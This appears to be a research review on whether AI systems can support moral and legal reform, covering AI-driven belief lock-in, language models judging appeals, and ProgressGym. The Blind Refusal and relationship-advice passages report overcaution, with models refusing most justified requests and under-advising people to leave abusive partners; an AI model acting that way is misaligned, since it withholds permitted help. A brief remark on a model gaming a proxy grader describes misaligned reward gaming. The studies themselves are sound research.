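*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers train models on what users say and users then learn from the models. Persuasion in only one of these directions does not by itself make a belief permanent. The paper uses "lock-in" for a state in which a belief becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

Their mathematical model has *N* agents, one AI system and *N* − 1 users, that all try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each agent takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. Each user combines her own measurements with the system's latest estimate. The system combines its own measurements with the users' latest estimates, as when a developer trains a model on its users' preferences.

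Agents give more weight to estimates that come with more confidence, but each agent multiplies another's confidence by a trust weight. A weight of 1 leaves that confidence unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth. Let λ₁ be the system's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the system.

The users make one mistake. They treat the system's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier estimates, so they count the same measurements again. Suppose one user takes a measurement. The system absorbs it with weight λ₁ and passes it on to all *N* − 1 users, who each count it with weight λ₂. One round trip therefore multiplies the measurement's total weight among the users by

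(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. A measurement counts once, then another 0.25 times, then another 0.0625 times, and the total never exceeds about 1.33. All measurements end up counting about equally, their random errors cancel out, and everyone's estimate approaches the true value.

If both weights are 0.2, the multiplier is 4. After three round trips, a measurement has counted 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 times, while a new one has counted once. The first few measurements therefore outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes more and more certain of an estimate that contains those measurements' errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates reach the true value with probability 1 if the multiplier is 1 or less, and with probability 0 if it is greater than 1.

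With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. A system with millions of users would not necessarily cause it, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the system simply averaged its 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01, the multiplier would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the system more than they trust themselves.

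The model assumes that there is a true value to find, which fits moral realism better than constructivism. Much of the worry remains without this assumption, since a society that counts its first opinions 85 times will give little weight to what it learns later. But "false" in the model means any value that is not exactly right. With many users, the early errors may nearly cancel, so the group could lock in an estimate close to the truth.

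A more important difference from moral history is that the model's users make independent errors. Most people in Britain in 1700 had learned from one another to accept slavery, so averaging their opinions would not have removed the error they shared. If the users' measurements shared an error in this way, even a group with a multiplier below 1 would settle on the wrong answer. The model therefore describes how a system could stop people from using good evidence, but not how they get that evidence.

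The basic model also assumes that users never talk to each other. A more general theorem in the paper implies that conversation makes them more vulnerable to lock-in. Suppose that in the safe case, with 100 users and both weights at 0.05, each user also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of the other 99. Without the AI system, talking multiplies confidence by 0.99 per step, just below the threshold. With it, the multiplier rises to about 1.2, so the group locks in even though neither influence would have been enough alone.

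Conversation has this effect in the model because users only repeat their estimates to each other. Real people can also ask where a belief came from, and someone who learns that her friend got it from the same chatbot she used can stop treating it as independent evidence. Wood and the women she talked to shared experiences that no one had recorded, which is more like taking new measurements. Whether conversation protects dissent depends on how often people share unrecorded experiences in this way.

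### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions, summarized them and sent the summary back. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much they trusted the authority.

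The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1. On each topic, opinions converged over 200 rounds to near either 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg averaged around 0.5 at the start, with people on both sides, and around 0.9 at the end.

This result shows that the mechanism can work with arguments as well as numbers. It is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part and its biases may have made the opinions converge. The simulated people also gained no new experience between rounds, so only the authority could have changed their minds.

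Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is higher when these concepts are less similar to one another.

Overall, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users may have been learning to use the models for more purposes.

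They then looked at the dates when a new version replaced an old one. If models trained on newer human data speed up the loss of diversity, the trend should bend downward on those dates, while most other influences would change gradually. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three changes for which they had data, though one bend was ambiguous on other measures. They also followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences such as language and time. In that analysis, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

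Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. For example, a new version may have been better at some tasks than others, which changed what people used it for. The diversity measure is also an imperfect guide to dissent, because a campaigner who wrote to a chatbot about one injustice all year would score lower than someone who asked conventional questions about many subjects.

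The experiments by Frantzi and Teng show only that systems can change users' opinions, which is half of the loop. To test the other half, researchers would have to train a model on the changed opinions, return it to the same users, and compare them with people whose model had not been trained on those opinions. Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to run such trials, but that outside researchers could start with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

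## Do current models depart from established rules?

Judges sometimes depart from a rule because they dislike its result. To test whether a language model would do the same, the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. In *Judge AI* (2026), they report that the model followed precedent more closely than the judges did, and that how sympathetic the defendant was had little effect on its decisions.

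### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed the original experiment, published in 2016. They based it on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, who supplied Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. The judges in the experiment had to decide whether the law requires such proof.

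Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was one of two real rulings by the tribunal. One held that prosecutors need not prove specific direction, which favored upholding the conviction, and the other held that they must, which favored reversing it. Each judge received one of the four combinations and had an hour to decide. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

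Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each combination. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent favors | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
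| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's. GPT-4o upheld 90% and 84%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but changing the precedent moved its rate from 98% to 76%. Posner and Saran call the model, like the students, a formalist, meaning that it decides by legal rules alone. They call the judges realists, who also respond to other considerations.

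The individual rows weaken the case for both labels. GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favored reversal, perhaps because most real appeals fail and its training text reflects that. The judges' sympathy appears almost entirely in the first row, and each row has only about eight judges, so a few different votes would change the pattern. The judges also upheld more convictions when the precedent favored reversal than when it favored upholding them, which neither formalism nor realism predicts.

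None of the written explanations mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges cited it in 61% of theirs. The model never discussed policy, whereas 63% of the students did, so it only partly resembles them.

### Attempts to change the model's decisions

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it forecast 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. They also told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. GPT-4o acknowledged Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Sympathy still had no significant effect, while the effect of precedent disappeared.

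Another attempt used Lon Fuller's 1949 article "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told the model to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. In its realist opinion, it added remarks about modern warfare and accountability to support the same result. GPT-4o could therefore describe how a judge might depart from the precedent, but it did not depart from it in its own decisions.

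Posner and Saran (2025) reported no success with such prompts in the first version of their paper. The published version includes a partial exception. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy made a difference, but in the wrong direction, because the model endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often. Asking the model to imagine it was a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing.

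They also repeated the experiment with newer models and other settings, and 12 of the 14 versions came closer to the students than to the judges, though not necessarily close. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was probably more bound by precedent than either group. Its rates differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by about 60. A model that followed the precedent every time, in both directions, would have similar gaps of about 35 and 58 points.

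### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War-crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran next replicated an experiment about a routine question. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern the damages after a car accident. A woman had been severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

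The judges sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The accident always happened in one state while both people lived in the other, so the two courts should have reached opposite answers. The experimenters also varied which person deserved more sympathy, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer.

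These three features, with two options each, gave eight versions of the case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times. It reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90%, and two other models from before GPT-5 scored only 50%. Sympathy for either person had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models.

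The judges' departures from the law had a pattern, even though their score of 52% resembles guessing. The law called for the Kansas cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The judges avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more room to do so. Some of the less advanced models, including GPT-4o, also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

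Not every departure was an error. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, such as where the injury occurred, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always points to the state where both people lived. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the woman had received treatment there. The 52% figure therefore probably understates how faithfully the judges followed the law.

In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The judges who avoided the cap had moved in the same direction the law later did, though perhaps for different reasons. But a judge who avoided the cap by picking Nebraska law would not have reformed the rule, because the decision would have helped one plaintiff and left the cap in place for everyone else in Kansas.

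### The official story in judicial opinions

Posner attributes the models' formalism mainly to their learning an "official story" about law. In opinions, judges present their decisions as required by law and seldom describe their other motives. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report on his April 2026 lecture, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argues that models trained on such texts can reproduce the rhetoric of judging but not how judges actually decide. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, the judges' explanations gave no sign that sympathy had affected them, so a model trained on those explanations would not learn that it had.

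The official story is a plausible but untested explanation for the models' formalism. Posner and Saran also suggest that developers may have trained the models to respect the rule of law. Comparing a model before and after preference training could help separate the two explanations. If the formalism came from the official story, the model should already show it before preference training.

Even if Posner is right, the official story still includes courts changing the law. When the Supreme Court overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, for example, it presented the reform as the correction of a legal mistake. A model trained on such opinions has learned how courts justify overruling precedent as well as following it.

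Posner and Saran are also unsure whether formalism makes a model a better or a worse judge. They lean toward worse, because the models decide like students and hardly anyone wants students as judges. This inference is weak, because students' lack of experience does not make them wrong to ignore whether a defendant is likeable.

### What a test of reform would require

Resisting sympathy is different from refusing reform. A judge who frees a likeable defendant doesn't change the law, and reformers of a biased court often ask its judges to pay less attention to who the defendant is. Neither experiment tested whether a model would overrule an unjust rule. In the war-crimes appeal, each precedent was a defensible reading of the tribunal's statute. In the accident case, the only question was which state's existing law applied.

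A direct test could borrow the two-by-two design, varying whether the precedent is plainly unjust or merely debatable and whether the court has the power to overrule it. A good reforming judge would overrule only when the precedent was plainly unjust and the court had the power. A model that never overruled would be too rigid, and one that overruled in all four cases would be ignoring the limits on its authority. Researchers would have to invent the legal system, since a model that condemned segregation might only be reproducing *Brown* from its training data.

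Some existing tests cover parts of this task. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gives models a Supreme Court opinion and asks which earlier case it overruled, which tests whether they can recognize a legal change that a court has already made. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asks, among other things, whether courts should be bound by precedent or adapt the law over time. GPT-4o's response to Fuller's judges suggests that a model's answer to such a question may not predict its decisions.

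Models can also look beyond a rule's wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses rules whose wording and purpose can conflict, such as a ban on shoes meant to keep a floor clean. In earlier experiments, models' judgments in such cases correlated very highly with people's. This ability could help a judge avoid absurd results, but it depends on accepting the rule's purpose, which a reformer may think is wrong.

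### Requests to break unjust rules

The closest test of how models treat unjust rules concerns users who want to evade them. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. Others came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, were unfairly applied, or allowed for a justified exception. One user was a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government. Automatic checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

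Pattison and colleagues sent requests for help breaking rules to 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, all newer than GPT-5. The models gave usable help in 24.6% of cases where the user had good reason to break the rule, and in 4.2% of cases where the rule was fair. They helped more often when the request was justified, but still declined three-quarters of the justified requests. Some of those requests called for dangerous knowledge, but the models declined about 60% of the ones that did not.

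Responses discussed whether the user had to comply with the rule in 57.5% of the justified cases. The true share is probably lower, because another model sorted the responses and human reviewers found that it overcounted these discussions. In many responses, the model recognized that something was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. The GPT-5.4 versions helped in only about 8% to 11% of the justified cases. Grok 4 helped in 58% of them, but it also helped in a third of the cases where the rule was fair, so it was mostly just more permissive.

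These results concern help with evading rules, not with reforming them. Pattison and colleagues deliberately left out requests for help with lawful challenges, such as drafting a complaint. They also counted a response as a refusal if it referred the user to a lawyer without explaining how to break the rule. Such a referral might be more useful to a reformer than instructions for evasion, since secretly evading a rule leaves it in force. Charles Hamilton Houston, for example, needed plaintiffs who would challenge segregation in court.

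Breaking a rule can be part of a reform. Homer Plessy, for example, broke Louisiana's segregation law to create a test case. Requests for help with such acts fall under justified exceptions, a category that includes civil disobedience. The models helped with 22.7% of requests in that category, the lowest rate for any kind of justified request.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, found a similar gap in personal advice. He gave four inexpensive, widely used models 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships and compared their advice with the most popular human comments. In 153 of the posts, at least 70% of the substantial, well-rated comments leaned toward leaving the partner, often because of abuse or infidelity. The models identified many of the same problems but recommended leaving about half as often as people did. The forum rewards blunt advice, so the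 human rate is not necessarily the right one. But uncertainty alone does not explain the models' caution, because the gap was widest where the human commenters agreed most.

### Closer to human morality, or further away

Two studies of moral judgment seem to contradict each other. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models come closer to human preferences, while *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that more capable models move further from them.

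Takemoto used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Nine factors vary, including the number of people, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. He gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 versions of language models, estimated how much each factor affected each model's choices, and measured the overall distance from the human averages. The distance *D* shrank with the number of parameters *S*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, roughly as

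*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10.

A model ten times larger than another is about 21% closer to the human averages, and one a thousand times larger is about half as far away. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

Kirgis asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 acts from zero to four, then compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Each act violated either one kind of value or only a social norm. For example, an employee violates loyalty by joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and a girl violates authority by taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders. Most models judged violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly than Americans did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly. For almost every developer, these differences were greater in the larger and more capable models. Kirgis calls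 these results preliminary, partly because they rest on few questions and one human sample.

Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. A model may agree with most people that a car should save five pedestrians rather than one, yet care less than they do about loyalty to an employer. None of the Moral Machine's nine factors measures loyalty. The human samples also differ, with one made up of internet users from many countries and the other representing Americans. Obeying authority overlaps most closely with the Moral Machine's factor for crossing the road legally, so researchers could check whether larger models also diverge from people on that factor.

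The models Kirgis tested took disobedience less seriously than Americans do, while GPT-5 applied legal rules without exception in Posner and Saran's study. This may be because Posner and Saran told the model it was a judge, whereas Kirgis asked how wrong an act was. People, too, sometimes apply a law in court that they think is unjust. A model's moral opinions therefore don't reliably predict how it would rule.

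How closely a model matches people's moral judgments doesn't show that it could improve moral practice. Matching average human preferences reproduces the status quo, and giving less weight to loyalty than people do isn't necessarily an improvement. That difference may also reflect developers' choices, because models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. Kirgis suggests, for example, that developers train models to be honest, which may lead the models to rate disloyal but honest behavior as less wrong.

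### Contradictory answers

Immanent criticism requires applying the same principle to different cases, so a model that contradicts itself would be an unreliable critic. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models stay consistent within one school of ethics. The schools were deontology, which judges acts by moral rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting.

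For each school and scenario, the researchers wrote three versions of a question, turned the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. Two answers would contradict each other if, for example, lying was always forbidden in one but permitted to prevent harm in the other. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The researchers only compared answers given under the same school, so disagreement between schools cannot explain the contradictions.

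The three models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Some of the questions also raised slightly different moral issues, which could justify different answers. GPT-5 got a perfect legal score, but the accident case had a definite rule to apply, so the score does not show that large models have solved the problem. GPT-4o was also unstable on a less clear-cut question. When Posner and Saran reran the war-crimes appeal with settings that should have reproduced each decision, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

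### Fewer viewpoints after training

Preference training can make a model's answers more uniform, but it may also remove views that a reformer needs. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe how a small difference in reward can become a large difference in behavior. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 55% of raters prefer the first. The usual method of estimating rewards turns this majority into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the mathematical optimum of the training, the odds of the first answer become

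new odds = old odds × *e*^(β × gap),

where β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. When β is 1, the model gives the first answer 55% of the time, which matches the raters. When β is 5, the share is 73%, and when β is 20, it is 98%. Nearly half of the raters preferred an answer that the model now almost never gives.

Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday decisions in which reasonable people's values differ, such as whether to put individual choice ahead of the wishes of the group. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of six such disagreements. The copies soon chose the trained side on almost all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when a user explicitly asked them to.

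In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the other view. They were seldom just refusing to give it. This matters for the claim that a language model can draw on the criticism in its training text. Even if that text includes every argument against an accepted norm, later one-sided training may leave the model unable to identify which side an argument supports.

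These experiments were deliberately one-sided. Developers normally train models toward many goals at once, so the loss in deployed systems may be much smaller. Such training could also help reformers by making an unpopular view the default. It may help explain why models can match people closely on some moral questions but differ on others, since training amplifies the preferences of the raters, who may agree with the public about saving lives but not about loyalty.

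Dierking and colleagues reversed some of the damage by training the models only to recognize which answer expressed which view. The models regained much of their ability to argue for the other side, and their default answers mostly stayed the same. The researchers also tested a method that lets a developer set how often each view appears. A developer could use it to keep a minority view in a model's answers, but would first have to decide which minority views deserve to be included.

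## Can the direction of moral improvement be learned from history?

In mathematics, systems trained on past writing have gone well beyond it. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from internal Claude models. Nobody had written these solutions down before, so a system that learns from a record can produce things the record does not contain.

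This was possible partly because people and programs can check a proof. The program Lean, for example, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. People still have to judge whether the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. But djbinder notes that a theorem stays proven once someone has proved it.

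No program can certify that a moral or legal reform is an improvement. The closest substitutes are consistency with principles people hold, good consequences, endorsement by later generations, and the consent of the people affected. A useful check would distinguish the abolition of slavery from changes that made things worse, preferably before a change takes effect.

### Four ways to check a reform

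Computers can already do part of a consistency check. For example, when an election law bars some groups from voting, they can find cases where the stated reason would also exclude people who are allowed to vote. But Alexander Stephens made the Confederacy's principles more consistent by rejecting equality, so his solution might also pass the check. Geometry also has consistent systems that contradict each other. Through a point not on a given line, flat geometry allows exactly one line that never meets the given line, while hyperbolic geometry allows infinitely many. Mathematicians can study both systems, but a country has to choose between slavery and freedom, and it needs more than consistency to make that choice.

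Consequences are a better guide when people agree on what to count. A legislature that lowers a speed limit to save lives can compare the number of deaths before and after. Emancipation was harder to assess. Jamaica exported far less sugar afterwards, so the reform would have looked like a failure to a planter who measured it by sugar and a success to someone who counted floggings. People also have to try a reform before they can observe its results. A model can forecast them, but its forecast relies on past reforms, and a new one may work differently.

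Later endorsement is not available when a reform is proposed, and it can change over time. Americans reached opposite conclusions about Prohibition in 1920 and 1933. A reform also changes the people who later judge it, since children who grow up under a new rule tend to find it normal, even if the rule is bad. Sceptics about moral progress also draw on this tendency.

A change of opinion is hard to interpret even over short periods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected moral preferences from more than 400 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Some people's answers shifted, apparently for different reasons. When participants' answers and ways of deciding were unstable, models trained on their preferences made more errors over time. A changed answer may mean that someone reconsidered, or only that they were tired. A system that influences opinion creates a further problem,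 because it could earn later endorsement by persuading people it had been right.

Reformers can ask for the consent of those affected in advance, which is an advantage of using it as a check. This check would have counted heavily against slavery, and probably against the "apprenticeship" that replaced it in 1834. But the planters were affected too, and they would have refused to consent to abolition. Requiring everyone's consent lets the people who profit from an injustice veto its abolition, while requiring only a majority's consent lets the majority oppress everyone else. Anderson's standard, which is what people could accept together, avoids this problem, but applying it takes the moral judgment that the check was meant to supply.

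People may also consent to an arrangement that wrongs them. In 1908, for example, a group of British women founded a national league to oppose votes for women. Animals and future generations cannot consent to anything. A model could predict what they or anyone else would say, but that prediction would not count as consent. It would also be least reliable for people like Carmita Wood, whose experience hardly appeared in writing.

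Each of these checks provides evidence, and a reform that passed all four would have a strong case. But the checks can conflict, and nobody has a formula for combining them. They are also slow. A developer can have Lean check thousands of attempted proofs and train the model on the successes, but asking some 300,000 enslaved people in Jamaica what they thought of apprenticeship would have taken months to test one proposal. A developer could train a second model to imitate their answers and use it as a quick check, but the first model would then learn to satisfy the second, even where it gets their answers wrong.

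### ProgressGym

Another approach is to look for the direction of improvement in history. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first full attempt. Its goal, called progress alignment, is to train AI to follow or anticipate changes in human values instead of fitting it to the values of one moment.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, legal documents and newspapers, almost all of it in English. They used it to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each of nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Each of the 18 models stands in for the people of its century.

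Qiu and colleagues measured a model's values by giving it 5,104 questions and turning the answers into 19 numbers. The numbers cover basic moral rules such as not deceiving, attitudes such as loyalty to a group, and views of the world. In one question, a student has missed an assignment and can either accept this or invent a family tragedy. The researchers measured how similar two models' values were by the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

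The project set three tasks for a system that learns from each century's model in turn:

- In PG-Follow, the system has to match the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the simulated people also learn from the system, and the score depends on how close their own values come to those of later centuries.

The third task raises the worry about lock-in on a small scale, because a system that taught people the values they already hold would keep those values from changing.

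### Extending a trend

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that track current values with systems that extrapolate, meaning that they extend past changes into the future. Suppose the share of people who support a reform was 0.2 in one century, 0.3 in the next and 0.5 in the latest. There are several ways to forecast the next figure:

| Method | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Support stays where it is | 0.5 |
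| Linear | The last step, 0.2, repeats | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Quadratic | Steps keep growing by 0.1, so the next is 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |

None of these forecasts depends on whether the reform is right, so the same methods would also forecast the growth of an injustice that was already spreading. From the late 1880s, one Southern state after another passed a law requiring separate railway cars for black passengers. Applied to the share of Southern states with such laws, the linear and quadratic methods would have forecast more of them.

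The most sophisticated method also doesn't necessarily give the most sensible forecast. The quadratic systems in ProgressGym forecast two centuries ahead. In the example, support would rise by 0.4 in the second step, reaching 1.2, or 120% of the population.

ProgressGym avoids impossible percentages by using preferences between pairs of answers, but its rule can produce stranger results. Each century's model prefers one of two answers, coded as +1 or −1. The size of an extrapolated number represents the strength of the preference, and the system trains on up to five copies of a strong preference. Suppose the model for the eighteenth century prefers an answer that defends slavery (−1), and the models for the nineteenth and twentieth prefer one that condemns it (+1 and +1). The changes between centuries are +2 and 0, so the quadratic rule continues them with −2 and then −4. That gives −1 for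 the twenty-first century and −5 for the twenty-second, a strong preference for the answer that defends slavery.

Once a reform has succeeded, it stops changing, and a quadratic curve would then project a decline. Qiu and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their rule. The linear rule would correctly leave the answer at +1, but applied a century earlier, it would have exaggerated the change.

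### The scores

The researchers ran every method with two kinds of preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly. The table gives the better score when the researchers tried two variants of a method. A perfect score is 8 on PG-Follow and 45 on the other two tasks.

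| Task and training | Tracking | Linear, one century ahead | Quadratic, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow, RLHF | 4.28 | 6.24 | 6.75 |
| PG-Follow, DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| PG-Predict, RLHF | 23.25 | 27.16 | 29.49 |
| PG-Predict, DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| PG-Coevolve, RLHF | 38.65 | Failed | Failed |
| PG-Coevolve, DPO | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Tracking and quadratic extrapolation each came first in three of the six rows, and linear extrapolation in none. The highest score for predicting later values, 31.68, came from tracking, which does not try to predict them. Quadratic extrapolation also did better than tracking at following current values under RLHF, a task it was not designed for. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it was more stable, because some of the other systems lost much of their ability to follow instructions after repeated training. In the two failed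 runs, the loss was so severe that the researchers could not finish the test. Some of the scores may therefore measure how well a model kept its abilities through training more than how well a method predicted values.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. They ran the tests only on the smaller models, and the historical data is a single sequence of nine centuries. Statisticians would hesitate to choose between a line and a curve on so little data, even if every point were accurate.

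### What the models of past centuries had already read

It is doubtful that the points were accurate, because Llama 3 had learned from an enormous amount of modern text before it was trained on anything from the thirteenth century. Another modern model, Mistral-7B, also cleaned the historical documents and translated older English into modern English. When asked about the relation between God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model answered that in many monarchies people often believe God appointed the king. A modern textbook would put it this way, but an English monk of 1250 would hardly have needed to mention other people's opinions.

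*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models wrote unconvincingly when told to write as if they lived in the past. Up to 20% of their outputs contained disclaimers, such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on period text helped, but human readers could still tell the results from authentic writing. Only training a model from scratch on old text guaranteed that it was free of anachronism.

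Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. On one group of moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. They suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. That may be true, but the answers would also be similar if all nine models had kept the views of the same modern model. If answers barely differ from century to century, a system can score well on prediction by hardly changing its own.

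More fundamentally, the scoring treats later values as better. For each century, PG-Predict takes the system's closest match to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. With three centuries, a system that perfectly matches the last and half-matches the others scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. One that perfectly matches the first and half-matches the others scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The scoring therefore assumes that the direction values took was progress, although the researchers describe their approach as value-neutral because it does not assume in advance which direction values should take. If the South had won the Civil War and its values had spread, the same formula would have rewarded a system for anticipating them.

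Most readers think that values have improved since the thirteenth century. That is a reasonable judgment about the period as a whole, and it could justify the scoring as a rough measure. But it doesn't show which present trends are improvements, and a reformer needs to know that.

Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot explain new moral concepts, which they think have been a main force in moral progress. A trend can be measured only once people have a concept of what to measure, so no series of figures about sexual harassment could have begun before Carmita Wood and her friends named it. The researchers therefore suggest that AI systems that reason about moral philosophy could supplement the data.

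Qiu's later research on lock-in studied the feedback between people and models that PG-Coevolve simulates. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) still presents ProgressGym as an example of alignment as moral progress. It also describes a proposal to judge a system by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole period instead of after each answer. This would allow for changing values without assuming that the latest are best, but someone would still have to decide which parties count.

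### A test with a model from before the reform

Researchers could learn more by training a model from scratch on text written before a certain date, then asking it which accepted practices of its time are wrong. They could compare its answers with the views of reformers and ordinary writers of the same period. The question should not name a particular practice, because naming one hints that someone objects to it.

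Suppose a model is trained on British writing up to 1913, when women could not vote in parliamentary elections, and 5% of the passages about the voting law condemn it. If the model also condemns the law in 5% of its answers, it is only sampling the record. If it condemns the law in 60% of its answers, and its reasons apply a principle that most writers of the time accepted, it is doing something closer to what John Stuart Mill did when he argued for women's suffrage.

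A partial measure of ordinary opinion already exists. For *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), annotators labeled parliamentary speeches as for or against women's suffrage. Some speeches are hard to label. In 1913 F. E. Smith, a well-known opponent of suffrage, told Parliament that nobody could win an election on the issue. According to the notes on his speech, readers could interpret it as either for or against suffrage.

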